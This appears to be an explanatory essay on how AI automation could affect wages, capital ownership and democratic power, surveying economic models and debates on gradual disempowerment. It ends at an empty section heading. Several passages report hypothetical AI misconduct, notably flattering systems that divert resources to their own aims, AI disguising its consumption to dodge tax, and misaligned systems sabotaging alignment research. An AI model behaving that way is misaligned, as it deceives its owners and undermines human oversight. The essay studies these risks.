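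This example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and additional machines increase the demand for the tasks that only people can do. Wages thus depend on a race between automation and investment. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing in the long run if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and collapse if it shrinks faster. Up to 9% a year, faster automation even makes wages grow faster. They simulate four scenarios:

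| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | They grow by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after five years | They collapse after about three years |
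| Bout of automation | Machines soon learn a large fraction of tasks, but some always remain too hard | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

The most important assumption is about whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. If there is no limit, people may always have enough left to do. If there is a limit, because a brain can do only so much, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

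The model also assumes that workers can move to any remaining task at once. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, an ever smaller group of superstars earns ever higher wages while most workers lose. How far wages collapse is less certain than why they do, because the model assumes that one unit of capital does exactly as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. If replacing a person took more capital, wages would settle at a higher level.

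### What sets the wage once AI can do everything

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers a case where the bottleneck argument seems to fail, in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. He assumes that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, and supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and design. The economy can grow without an increase in supplementary work.

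He proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even the bottlenecks people are least bad at, which comparative advantage might suggest leaving to them. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. Suppose that people make all the deliveries and machines do everything else. Each time the machines double their output, the same number of drivers has twice as much to deliver. Before long, an extra delivery is worth so much that somebody uses computing power to make it. Drivers can go on working alongside the machines, but the price of a delivery then depends on the cost of having a machine make it.

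The highest wage anyone can earn is therefore

value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

The phone worker's limit is $10, because a machine-hour is worth $50 and replacing her takes 0.2 machine-hours. People whose work firms have not automated earn less than the value of the machine time needed to replace them, because firms would automate their work too if they charged more. A potter might keep her job for life, but her pay would not keep up with the economy.

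The labour share falls towards zero for the same reason. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace all workers. If the economy has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, even if nobody's pay has dropped.

It is hard to estimate how much computing power would match one worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. By that measure, the computers would equal between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and human work would be extremely valuable. But an AI system doesn't have to imitate a brain to handle a call. Epoch AI's estimate of tens of millions of advanced agents suggests that much less computing power can do useful work, although an agent is not yet equal to a person.

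Despite the limit on wages, Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages, so in a competitive economy their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much. This applies to workers' combined earnings, so some could still earn less than before. The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

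In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would gain. They note that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines doing part of the work. They cite research finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also question whether computing power will keep growing so easily. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though better algorithms have made up for some of the slowdown. Slower growth in computing power would keep human labour valuable for longer.

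How wages change also depends on why automation is delayed. If AI can already do a job but computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually as more chips become available. If chips are plentiful but nobody has found the right algorithm, a worker might earn a high wage until someone finds it, and then see her pay drop at once to what the machine costs.

### The price of land and energy

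Restrepo's zone without AI would need farmland, but its farmers could lose that land to an AI company that earned more from solar panels than they did from crops. People in the zone could then no longer afford to produce as they used to, so the argument that their wages must hold up would fail.

Barnett expresses the problem in a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

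Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output, but nobody can double the land. As an invented example, let a be 0.6, b 0.3 and c 0.1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If it also multiplies capital by 100, wages fall by 37%, and technology would have to improve by 58% to restore them.

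AI might well improve technology by that much. Barnett thinks such improvement could keep wages high for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. He points out that growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to doubt endless growth, but it is hardly relevant to the next 20 years. His case for an early fall in wages depends on AI workers multiplying faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they would need.

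Fixed resources also weaken business as usual, the most hopeful of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. When the model includes a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of all income, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines, even though only people can do some tasks. The shortage of minerals discourages investment, so there is never enough capital to keep workers in demand.

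Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That would help a farmer who owned her fields, but not a tenant paying higher rent out of a lower wage. Expensive energy would not solve the phone worker's problem either. If it raised the price of a machine-hour from $1 to $50, she could earn $10 an hour, but her food and heating would also cost more.

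In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps to below subsistence, but they expect most people to be much better off because they would have other income, such as from investments. The three run a company that works on automating labour, so they have a stake in this conclusion. Their argument differs from the claim that people will keep paid work.

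### How wages can rise while the labour share falls

Average pay can rise while the labour share falls, because average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If automation raises output per worker from $100,000 to $150,000 a year and cuts the labour share from 60% to 50%, average pay rises from $60,000 to $75,000.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation has raised wages in the United States while lowering the labour share, which fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They prove that, under their assumptions, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages. Using data on 12 rich countries, they estimate that the labour share is above that level in all of them.

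In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share, say from 60% to 59.4%, goes with a wage increase of about 2.4%. Autor and Kausik attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the declining share. They estimate that a slight rise in the share after 1995 held back wage growth by about 6% in the 11 other countries. The size of these effects depends partly on the units used for capital per hour worked, such as dollars or thousands of dollars, because the formula uses its logarithm.

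Their key assumptions are that firms compete and that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. They acknowledge that wages would fall with the labour share if it fell because a few firms had gained the power to overcharge customers or underpay staff. Their result also implies that once the share is below its best level, further automation without more capital lowers wages. The estimates give some reason to expect the next round of automation to raise average pay, but they can't show what would happen near full automation, which is far outside the data. Even if average pay rose, some workers could end up poorer.

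### Buyers who want a human to do the work

Machines don't limit wages for work where the buyer wouldn't accept a machine at any price. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to see struggle and achieve. A faster robot would not replace them, just as cars have not replaced sprinters. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and fellow economist Phil Trammell, describes the "relational sector" as one candidate for what will remain scarce. This is roughly work where customers pay partly for contact with a person.

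Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They show that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. A country has few priests and judges, however, so this would depend on how many other jobs people wanted to protect.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. He is probably right about the diagnosis, since parents want the child to get well. The argument is weaker for therapy, where some patients want another person to understand them, and it fails for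 sport.

There is no good measure of how much people would spend on human work if machines offered the same service for less. Roughly a third of American employees work in health and social care, education, hotels, restaurants and entertainment. That share is best treated as an upper limit for these industries, because it includes workers whom few customers meet, such as hospital billing clerks and hotel laundry staff. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people spend more on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. But that evidence comes from a time when only people could provide most of these services, so it doesn't show whether customers wanted the person or only the service.

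Music is a better test, because listeners have been able to choose between live and recorded music for a century. They pay much more for a concert than for a recording, which shows that many of them value a live performer. Yet most of the music they hear is recorded, and cafes and cinemas that might once have hired a band now play recordings. Similarly, people still use horses for activities in which they specifically want a horse. The United States has several million, mostly for riding and sport, but far fewer than when horses pulled ploughs and wagons.

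Even a modest preference for human work could support high wages if the economy grew enough. Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year and pays $60 billion of it to workers. Then machines raise its income to $1,000 billion and take over everything except the work that buyers want a human to do. If buyers spend 6% of the new income on such work, workers still receive $60 billion. If they spend 1%, workers receive $10 billion, and average pay falls by five-sixths. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Even at 6%, workers could be worse off if land and food had become more expensive.

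The result also depends on who has the money. A singer and a barber can pay each other for songs and haircuts, but they can't buy food unless someone who sells it wants a song or a haircut. If a few owners received most of the country's income, everyone else would have work only if those owners spent a great deal on human company and performance. Even then, the money might go to the same few stars, since a few dozen human athletes can entertain a stadium of 50,000 people.

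## The argument that people stay in charge as owners, customers and voters

If machines did all the work, people could still own companies, spend money and vote. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson relies mostly on ownership. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that the income from production would have to go to someone, and he doubts that it would go to the machines.

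### Income from capital

Suppose the hammer company's robots and software earn $10 million a year after costs. They are property, so the money belongs to the shareholders, who are people. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to change this. An owner can let AI systems make as much money as possible without ever checking on them and still collect the profit.

He also considers AI systems that earn wages of their own. Because anyone can run more copies, competition could drive those wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people. One commenter replied that competition doesn't stop some companies from earning more than they spend and using the surplus to get further ahead. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of computing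 power, but thought they might come close.

Many people own too little capital to live on. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Phil Trammell's blog, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the country has about half its wealth in real estate, and an automated economy has little use for an ordinary house. People as a group could therefore receive all the income from capital while a large minority received none.

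Davidson thinks a few owners, executives and officials will probably end up holding the power. He guesses that, if engineers solve AI alignment, a future in which nobody holds power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Even the present distribution of wealth might not last. *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that the gap between rich and poor will widen, because rich people save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Such companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. If two people start with the same sum and reinvest everything, one at 12% a year and the other at 10%, the first has about two and a half times as much after 50 years. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that the distribution would stay the same, because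 everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. A person with a thousandth of the country's wealth would then always have a thousandth.

Extreme inequality need not mean poverty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Once their wealth had doubled 16 times, that 1% would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. The recipients would live well, but they would be relatively disempowered because they would depend on gifts they had no power to demand.

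### How owners could lose their share

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) compares human owners to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government. They were ideally placed to finance factories and railways, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence.

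One reason was that the valuable form of capital shifted from land to factories, which aristocrats knew little about. Diversifying through an index fund may not protect investors today from the same mistake, because these funds hold mostly established companies. Millidge argues that in an economic revolution most of the growth goes to new companies, which often need little outside money. Kulveit makes the same point in a reply under Davidson's notes. Another commenter adds that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

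This kind of loss doesn't require misaligned AI, but it moves wealth from some people to others. A law that keeps small investors out of private companies would probably keep AI systems out too. People as a whole would lose their share only if AI systems owned things themselves.

Millidge thinks AI systems that use people's capital would keep some of the gains and invest them. Owners can't predict exactly what a new kind of business will earn, so they can't charge the AI systems the full value of the capital. He considers it practically impossible for the original owners to keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all the new value.

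How fast people's share of the world's capital would shrink depends on how much of their returns goes to AI systems. Suppose that people own all the capital at first, that total capital doubles every decade, and that people keep only half the returns on what they own, while AI systems get the other half and keep all their own returns. After a century, people are 58 times richer but own less than 6% of the capital. If only 1% of people's returns goes to AI systems, people still own 95% after a century, and their share takes almost 1,400 years to fall to half. If capital doubled every year instead, that would take about 140 years.

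Millidge expects most people to live better during this period than they do now, and thinks their political power would outlast their economic power. He also sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that work for themselves when a company could build obedient ones. Systems that work for themselves might still arise through mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. His remedy is to prevent AI systems from replicating, trading and supporting themselves independently.

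The comparison with aristocrats is weakest here, because the industrialists who overtook them were people with a legal right to keep what they earned. *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that AI entrepreneurs will be property that owners pass down to their heirs, so new fortunes would no longer displace old ones. Millidge's argument therefore works only if misaligned AI accumulates wealth against its owners' wishes or the law lets AI systems own property. Owners might not unite against such a law. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Millidge's essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, pointed out that the aristocracy was never one class with a single interest. The same is true of owners today, and some might profit from giving AI systems more independence.

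Millidge also argues that owners could lose control before they lose their shares. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would be even faster and better informed. This gap in knowledge could be disastrous if the AI managers don't try to do what shareholders want, but it may do little harm if they do, just as a patient can benefit from a surgeon without understanding surgery.

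Davidson describes how this might happen while trying to build the strongest case for everyone losing power. In his scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI systems that flatter their users and are very good at making money. The systems spend over 99% of what they control on their own aims, but anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. People tell themselves that the systems' projects are as worthwhile as their own, and stop asking for systems that would tell them otherwise. Davidson considers the scenario coherent but unlikely. It depends on misaligned AI, though not on AI that seeks power.

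### Whether a state could seize companies without losing output

Shareholders also depend on the state to enforce their ownership. Kulveit thinks this dependence matters more once wages are gone. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a shareholder living on dividends would have nothing to fall back on if she lost her shares. She could lose them even if every AI system were obedient.

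Obedient AI might make the owners' position worse. Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that AI systems would keep working after the state had seized their company.

He is probably right about factories that already exist, but seizing them could still reduce the number that owners build later. If the government takes one company's robots, other owners have a reason to spend their profits instead of reinvesting them, or to build their next factories abroad. *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that in an economy that grows by adding machines, a lower saving rate slows growth even in the long run, which it doesn't do today. The state could avoid this by taking every company at once and investing the profits itself, so occasional seizures could slow growth more than taking over the whole economy.

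Seizing the companies also leaves people in charge, at least at first, because the officials who take them gain what the shareholders lose. Unless those officials later hand over their own power, Borretti's argument leads to Davidson's conclusion that a few people end up in control.

### Why firms would dismiss their own customers

Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces its staff reduces demand for what companies in general sell. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why this might not stop any company from doing so.

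Suppose ten equal companies make everything that people in a remote country buy. A worker earns $50,000, and AI would do her job for $30,000. If her company dismisses her, she replaces a quarter of her lost income through other work or benefits. People spend 80% of their income at the ten companies, so her spending falls by

80% × 75% × $50,000 = $30,000

The company that dismissed her saves $20,000 and loses a tenth of her spending, or $3,000, so it gains $17,000. The other nine lose $27,000 between them. If all ten companies replace one worker, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000 in sales. They would all be better off keeping their staff, yet each does better by replacing a worker whatever the others do. An agreement to keep workers would have to be enforced, because each company would profit from breaking it.

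A single company that owned the whole market would bear the entire loss and keep its workers. The more companies there are, the smaller the share each one bears, so competition makes the problem worse. In a more realistic version, each additional task is harder to automate than the last, and companies stop when automating another wouldn't raise their own profits. In one example, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the industry and replace 30% of the income they lose, and there are very many companies. These companies automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits.

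In the model, some policies help people without changing what companies do. A basic income paid to everyone raises sales, but the company in the example still gains $17,000 by dismissing a worker. A tax on profits doesn't change its decision either, because the company keeps the same fraction of its profit whichever choice it makes. A tax of $27,000 for each worker replaced would change the decision, because the company would then bear the whole loss it causes. Paying displaced workers, or retraining them for jobs that pay as much as their old ones, would also help because those workers would go on spending.

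The main weakness is that the basic model assumes owners spend nothing on the industry's products, so money that moves from wages to profits doesn't return to the companies as sales. In a whole economy, the $20,000 that a company saves becomes the income of someone who may spend or invest it. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let some of this income return as demand, the problem shrinks. Their result is therefore more convincing for a chain of cheap restaurants, whose customers are mostly workers, than for the economy as a whole. They also measure money rather than goods. As sales fall in the model, prices fall too, so people who still have an income can buy more with it.

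### Whether an economy could run without most people's spending

Apart from foreign trade, a country's output goes to consumers, investment or the government. If most consumers lost their income, higher investment and government spending could in principle make up for the lost consumer spending.

The investment would need financing. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for its own expansion without workers' savings. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of a person but which its owner can accumulate like machinery. What they call breakaway happens when

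savings from machinery + savings from artificial labour ≥ investment needed to continue automating

In a hypothetical economy, continued automation needs $280 billion a year. Owners of machinery receive $400 billion and save 40% of it, while owners of artificial labour receive $200 billion and save half. Their savings come to $260 billion, so the remaining $20 billion has to come from workers. Then AI replaces more workers, and the income from artificial labour rises to $280 billion. The owners now save $300 billion, which is enough to fund automation without anyone else's money.

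If workers' income fell from $400 billion to $300 billion while all other income rose from $600 billion to $680 billion, the country's total income would drop from $1,000 billion to $980 billion. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can become easier to finance even when it reduces output, if enough income moves to people who save a lot of it. They also find that building up artificial labour can raise workers' income if it is a poor enough substitute for them. Their model covers how new factories could be financed, but not who would want their products.

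A small number of very patient people might finance companies that only supply one another, though Alexander doubted that anyone would. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that, without heavy taxes, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest and saved almost all their income. An owner who spent 1% of her profits and invested the rest in mines, chips and power stations would be a customer mainly for more of them. Owners might invest this way if they mostly wanted to stay ahead of other owners.

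AI systems could also become buyers. The AI agents in the *AI Agent Economics* (2026) experiments had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Without being told to trade, they produced things, exchanged resources and negotiated over access to opportunities. This shows that agents can trade when their environment gives them something to trade, but not that they would own anything in the real economy. Davidson points out that AI systems with no savings might still spend heavily on computing power to run themselves. This spending serves people if the systems are doing useful work, but he concedes that an AI system might disguise its own consumption as a business expense, which would also help it avoid tax.

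Even an economy that follows consumers' wishes may ignore people who have no money. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that a fully automated economy should provide what people want, as measured by what they buy. It draws on the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich to argue that a central planner pursuing this goal and a free market would reach essentially the same result. When purchases are the measure, someone who spends $1 million counts a hundred times as much as someone who spends $10,000, and someone who spends nothing does not count.

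People who have money may not freely choose what they want. Davidson expects them to reward films, news and ideas that are good for them, and to copy people who are visibly doing well. Kulveit replies that culture shapes customers' preferences. He gives the example of anonymous political accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose authors depend on the income from their posts. He claims these authors influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But if a company that earns money from attention owns these systems, its shareholders may prefer content that people can't stop watching.

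### Votes and the example of oil states

People with neither wages nor shares would be customers only if the government gave them money, so their position would depend on their votes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government which no longer needed its citizens' work and taxes would stop listening to them. States funded mainly by oil are the closest thing to a test of this fear.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested this was partly because a government that collects little tax faces fewer demands to account for its spending, and because it can use oil income to buy support and pay for police.

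Other researchers dispute that oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals had not generally made a country less democratic over time. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the damage began in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and started to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on whether a country's rulers can live on the proceeds from oil, rather than on how much oil it has.

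Oil doesn't seem to have the same effect everywhere. Norway was a stable democracy with a well-run civil service before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while living largely on oil, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Strong institutions may protect democracy in a country that suddenly becomes rich from oil, but they don't guarantee that it will survive.

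AI income would resemble oil income in that a government could collect it from a few large companies without most citizens' cooperation. It would differ in three ways:

- Oil states still need people to work and to fight, though several Gulf states rely heavily on foreign workers who can't vote. With full automation, a government would not need anyone's labour, foreign or domestic.
- An oil field can't move, but a company can build its next data centre abroad. The government would therefore have more reason to please the owners than an oil state has.
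- Most authoritarian oil states were not established democracies when the oil money arrived. Many of the countries that lead in AI or use it heavily are.

The first two make the outlook worse than the experience of oil states suggests, and the third makes it better for countries that are already democratic.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* says that democracy could survive after labour has lost its value. It argues that people can have power because production needs their work or because they can cause destruction, and that AI might spread the second kind of power widely, for example by helping more people to make biological weapons. The essay expresses hope for a safer arrangement that would still give everyone enough power to demand a say, but it doesn't describe one. It also acknowledges that a robot army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. An ability to do harm is also a poor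 basis for democracy, since a government would have good reason to take it away.

Kulveit doubts that formal power protects anyone for long. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how the government raises or spends it. A commenter replied that British kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. By this reading, the example better fits a violent takeover that frightens other rulers into giving way. The commenter added, as a less important reason, that the best writers were commoners, whose arguments persuaded some kings and aristocrats to give up power. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, they might persuade voters to do the same.

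### Taxing AI and owning it publicly

Voters who still have influence could use it to secure an income that doesn't depend on work. *Position*, the paper on token taxes, proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models. Companies bill for this use by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every dollar it billed. The government where the customer lives would collect the tax, so even countries without AI companies or data centres would receive money.

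An AI company could underreport its tokens, partly because customers can't see all the text a model produces while it reasons. The paper proposes that cloud providers check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The paper acknowledges that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. A company could also avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers, which might force governments to track advanced chips.

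A more basic problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage investment. A family would pay it on a chatbot subscription, but the hammer company would pay nothing on an agent that replaced a clerk. The tax could raise money, but unlike the tax on replaced workers in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it would not give companies a reason to keep their workers.

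The token tax would have other drawbacks. AI companies might pass it on to customers or move elsewhere, and the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services. The paper suggests protecting innovation by charging the full rate only once AI profits are very large. But it also urges governments to act before they lose their reason to care about citizens. A law passed now could take effect later, though a government that no longer needed its voters could repeal it.

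*Capital in the 22nd Century* argues for a high tax on capital, with higher rates for richer people. This would tax owners directly, but it would discourage saving and drive investment abroad. If an investor earns 5% a year and puts all her profits into a country with lower taxes, she will have twice as much capital there as at home in around a decade. If robots earn her 100% a year, it will take no more than a year. The tax would therefore need close international cooperation, but any country might gain by refusing to cooperate. Taxes on inheritance might discourage saving less. Land can't be moved abroad, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits how much a tax on them could raise.

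A government could instead own shares in AI companies and pay the public from the profits. Paying one person $20,000 a year would take $500,000 worth of shares at an annual return of 4%, or $100,000 worth at 20%. The government would have to buy the shares, tax companies to pay for them or take them by force. If it also ran the companies, officials would control most of the economy.

Public ownership could also create the problem described in the oil research, because the government would get its money from profits instead of its citizens' taxes. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans could vote him out and had other income, but people who lived entirely on such a dividend would be far more vulnerable to a cut.

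Davidson suggests giving the shares to individuals. The government would tax AI and give everyone money that they would be legally required to invest, spending only the returns. Once everyone had enough invested, the government would no longer need to redistribute income each year. People could not sell their shares in an emergency, and small investors might earn less than large ones. People would also still need the state to protect their property, but taking shares from millions of voters would be harder than cutting yearly payments.

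### Delegation and time to respond

Davidson thinks people might be better off if they handed many decisions to AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their goals could handle complicated problems better. He compares human leaders in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old making important decisions. If every voter had an AI system representing their political interests, people might have more influence over the government than they do now.

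Kulveit asks whose goals the AI systems would share. If government systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, or why systems that served the state wouldn't protect its people, as the state is supposed to do.

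Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what alignment means. Kulveit says that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems do what their developers want and resolve conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. He agrees that the argument depends on AI being misaligned if alignment means acting on what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson replies that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Delegating to AI is clearly good for people only under the stronger definition, and a company that sells AI to other companies has little reason to aim for that.

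Davidson also expects a slow process to leave time to respond. People could watch gradual disempowerment unfold, learn how it worked and use AI to help them stop it, whereas a sudden takeover might succeed before anyone noticed. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because society could set millions of AI systems to research the problem, each thinking over 100 times as fast as a person. Fairly well-aligned systems would make their successors better aligned, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, which would be a more familiar danger than gradual disempowerment.

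However, companies may not use a solution even if one is found. One commenter expects safer AI systems to perform much worse than less safe ones, so competition would favour the less safe ones. For example, if a fully trustworthy purchasing agent cost the hammer company 20% more than its rival's agent, the company might choose the cheaper one even though everyone knew how to build the trustworthy one.

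Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments could lose the ability to respond while they wait. They would use up their money and experts on one visible crisis after another until nobody was left to plan further ahead. In his simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. Those dates are not forecasts, because they depend on the numbers he put into a simple model, but the loss could still be lasting because experts who leave a government are hard to replace.

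People might also see the danger and accept it. The commenter who worries about safer systems imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterward. Each person who takes such a bargain gains an advantage now and puts pressure on others to take it too. Shareholders could face a milder version of this choice. If their wealth doubled every few years while their share of the economy shrank, they would have little immediate reason to object, even though they had time to do so.

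## When replacing a worker saves money and when it loses money

Real machines make mistakes, and a firm that uses them has to pay somebody to find the mistakes or else bear the damage. A machine with a low price can therefore cost more than the worker it replaces. The hammer company's rival wins because its robots cost far less than people and never make mistakes, but competition between real firms only pushes them to replace people on tasks where the machine is still cheaper after they have paid for its failures.

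### The cost of one task

For any single task, the machine is the cheaper choice if

machine cost + checking + (machine's failure rate × loss per failure) < wage + (person's failure rate × loss per failure)

The machine's failure rate includes only the mistakes that get past the checker. The wage includes payroll taxes and anything else the employer pays for the person's time.

Suppose a freight company pays a clerk $30 for each customs form she fills in, and 1% of her forms contain a mistake that holds up a shipment. An AI system fills in a form for $2. A colleague spends $6 worth of time checking it, and 4% of the forms still go out with such a mistake. If a held-up shipment costs the company $500, each form costs $35 with the clerk and $28 with the machine. If the shipments are fresh food and a delay costs $2,000, each form costs $50 with the clerk and $88 with the machine. Before counting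 mistakes, the machine saves $22 a form, but three more forms in every hundred go out with one, so replacing the clerk saves money only if a mistake costs less than $22 ÷ 0.03, or about $733.

The company could also stop checking. Suppose this raises the machine's failure rate only from 4% to 5%:

| Loss per failure | Clerk | Machine with a checker | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $35 | $28 | $27 |
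| $650 | $36.50 | $34 | $34.50 |
| $2,000 | $50 | $88 | $102 |

At $500 a mistake, the company saves another $1 a form by dropping the check, because the checker costs $6 and prevents only $5 in losses. When mistakes cost this little, the checker loses work as well as the clerk. With these numbers, a machine checked by a person is the best choice only when a mistake costs between $600 and $733. Above that, the company should keep the clerk. The range would be much wider if the checker caught more mistakes. A checker who cut the failure rate from 8% to 4% would be worth the $6 whenever a mistake cost more than $150.

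Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, base a mathematical model of a company on this kind of comparison. They count the risks of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation as part of the cost of both people and machines. They also divide the cost of developing an AI system among all the places that use it, so the system gets cheaper per task as more places adopt it, even if it never improves. Since some tasks are riskier than others, a company in the model may keep people for some and use machines for the rest, just as the freight company might keep its clerk for fresh food. These results depend on the premise that the cost of an AI system rises with its abilities no faster than pay rises with skill, and Banerjee and Singh don't claim that this holds everywhere.

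### Trials with programmers

Companies seldom publish what their mistakes cost them, so the formula is hard to fill in for most jobs. Programming is the best-studied exception, because computers record who made each change and whether colleagues accepted it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in large public projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI, and those tasks took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. Both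 the programmers and the experts would therefore have advised an employer to buy the tools, even though they slowed the work.

The trial used models from early 2025 and programmers who knew their projects unusually well. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten returning programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new programmers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

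METR considers these results unreliable because AI had become too popular to test in this way. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saves the most time and underestimated the true gain. METR concluded in a progress report from the same month that the newer models did appear to speed programmers up materially.

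Other trials have found gains even with older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen programmers an assistant that suggests the next lines of code. Across 4,867 programmers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks (with a standard error of about ten percentage points), and less experienced people gained more. These experiments counted finished tasks, and that count can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces. METR's trial instead timed tasks that the programmers had defined in advance, though this is unlikely to explain the whole difference in results. The METR programmers were also experts on old and complicated projects, where an assistant is less useful.

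### What happened to checking at one company

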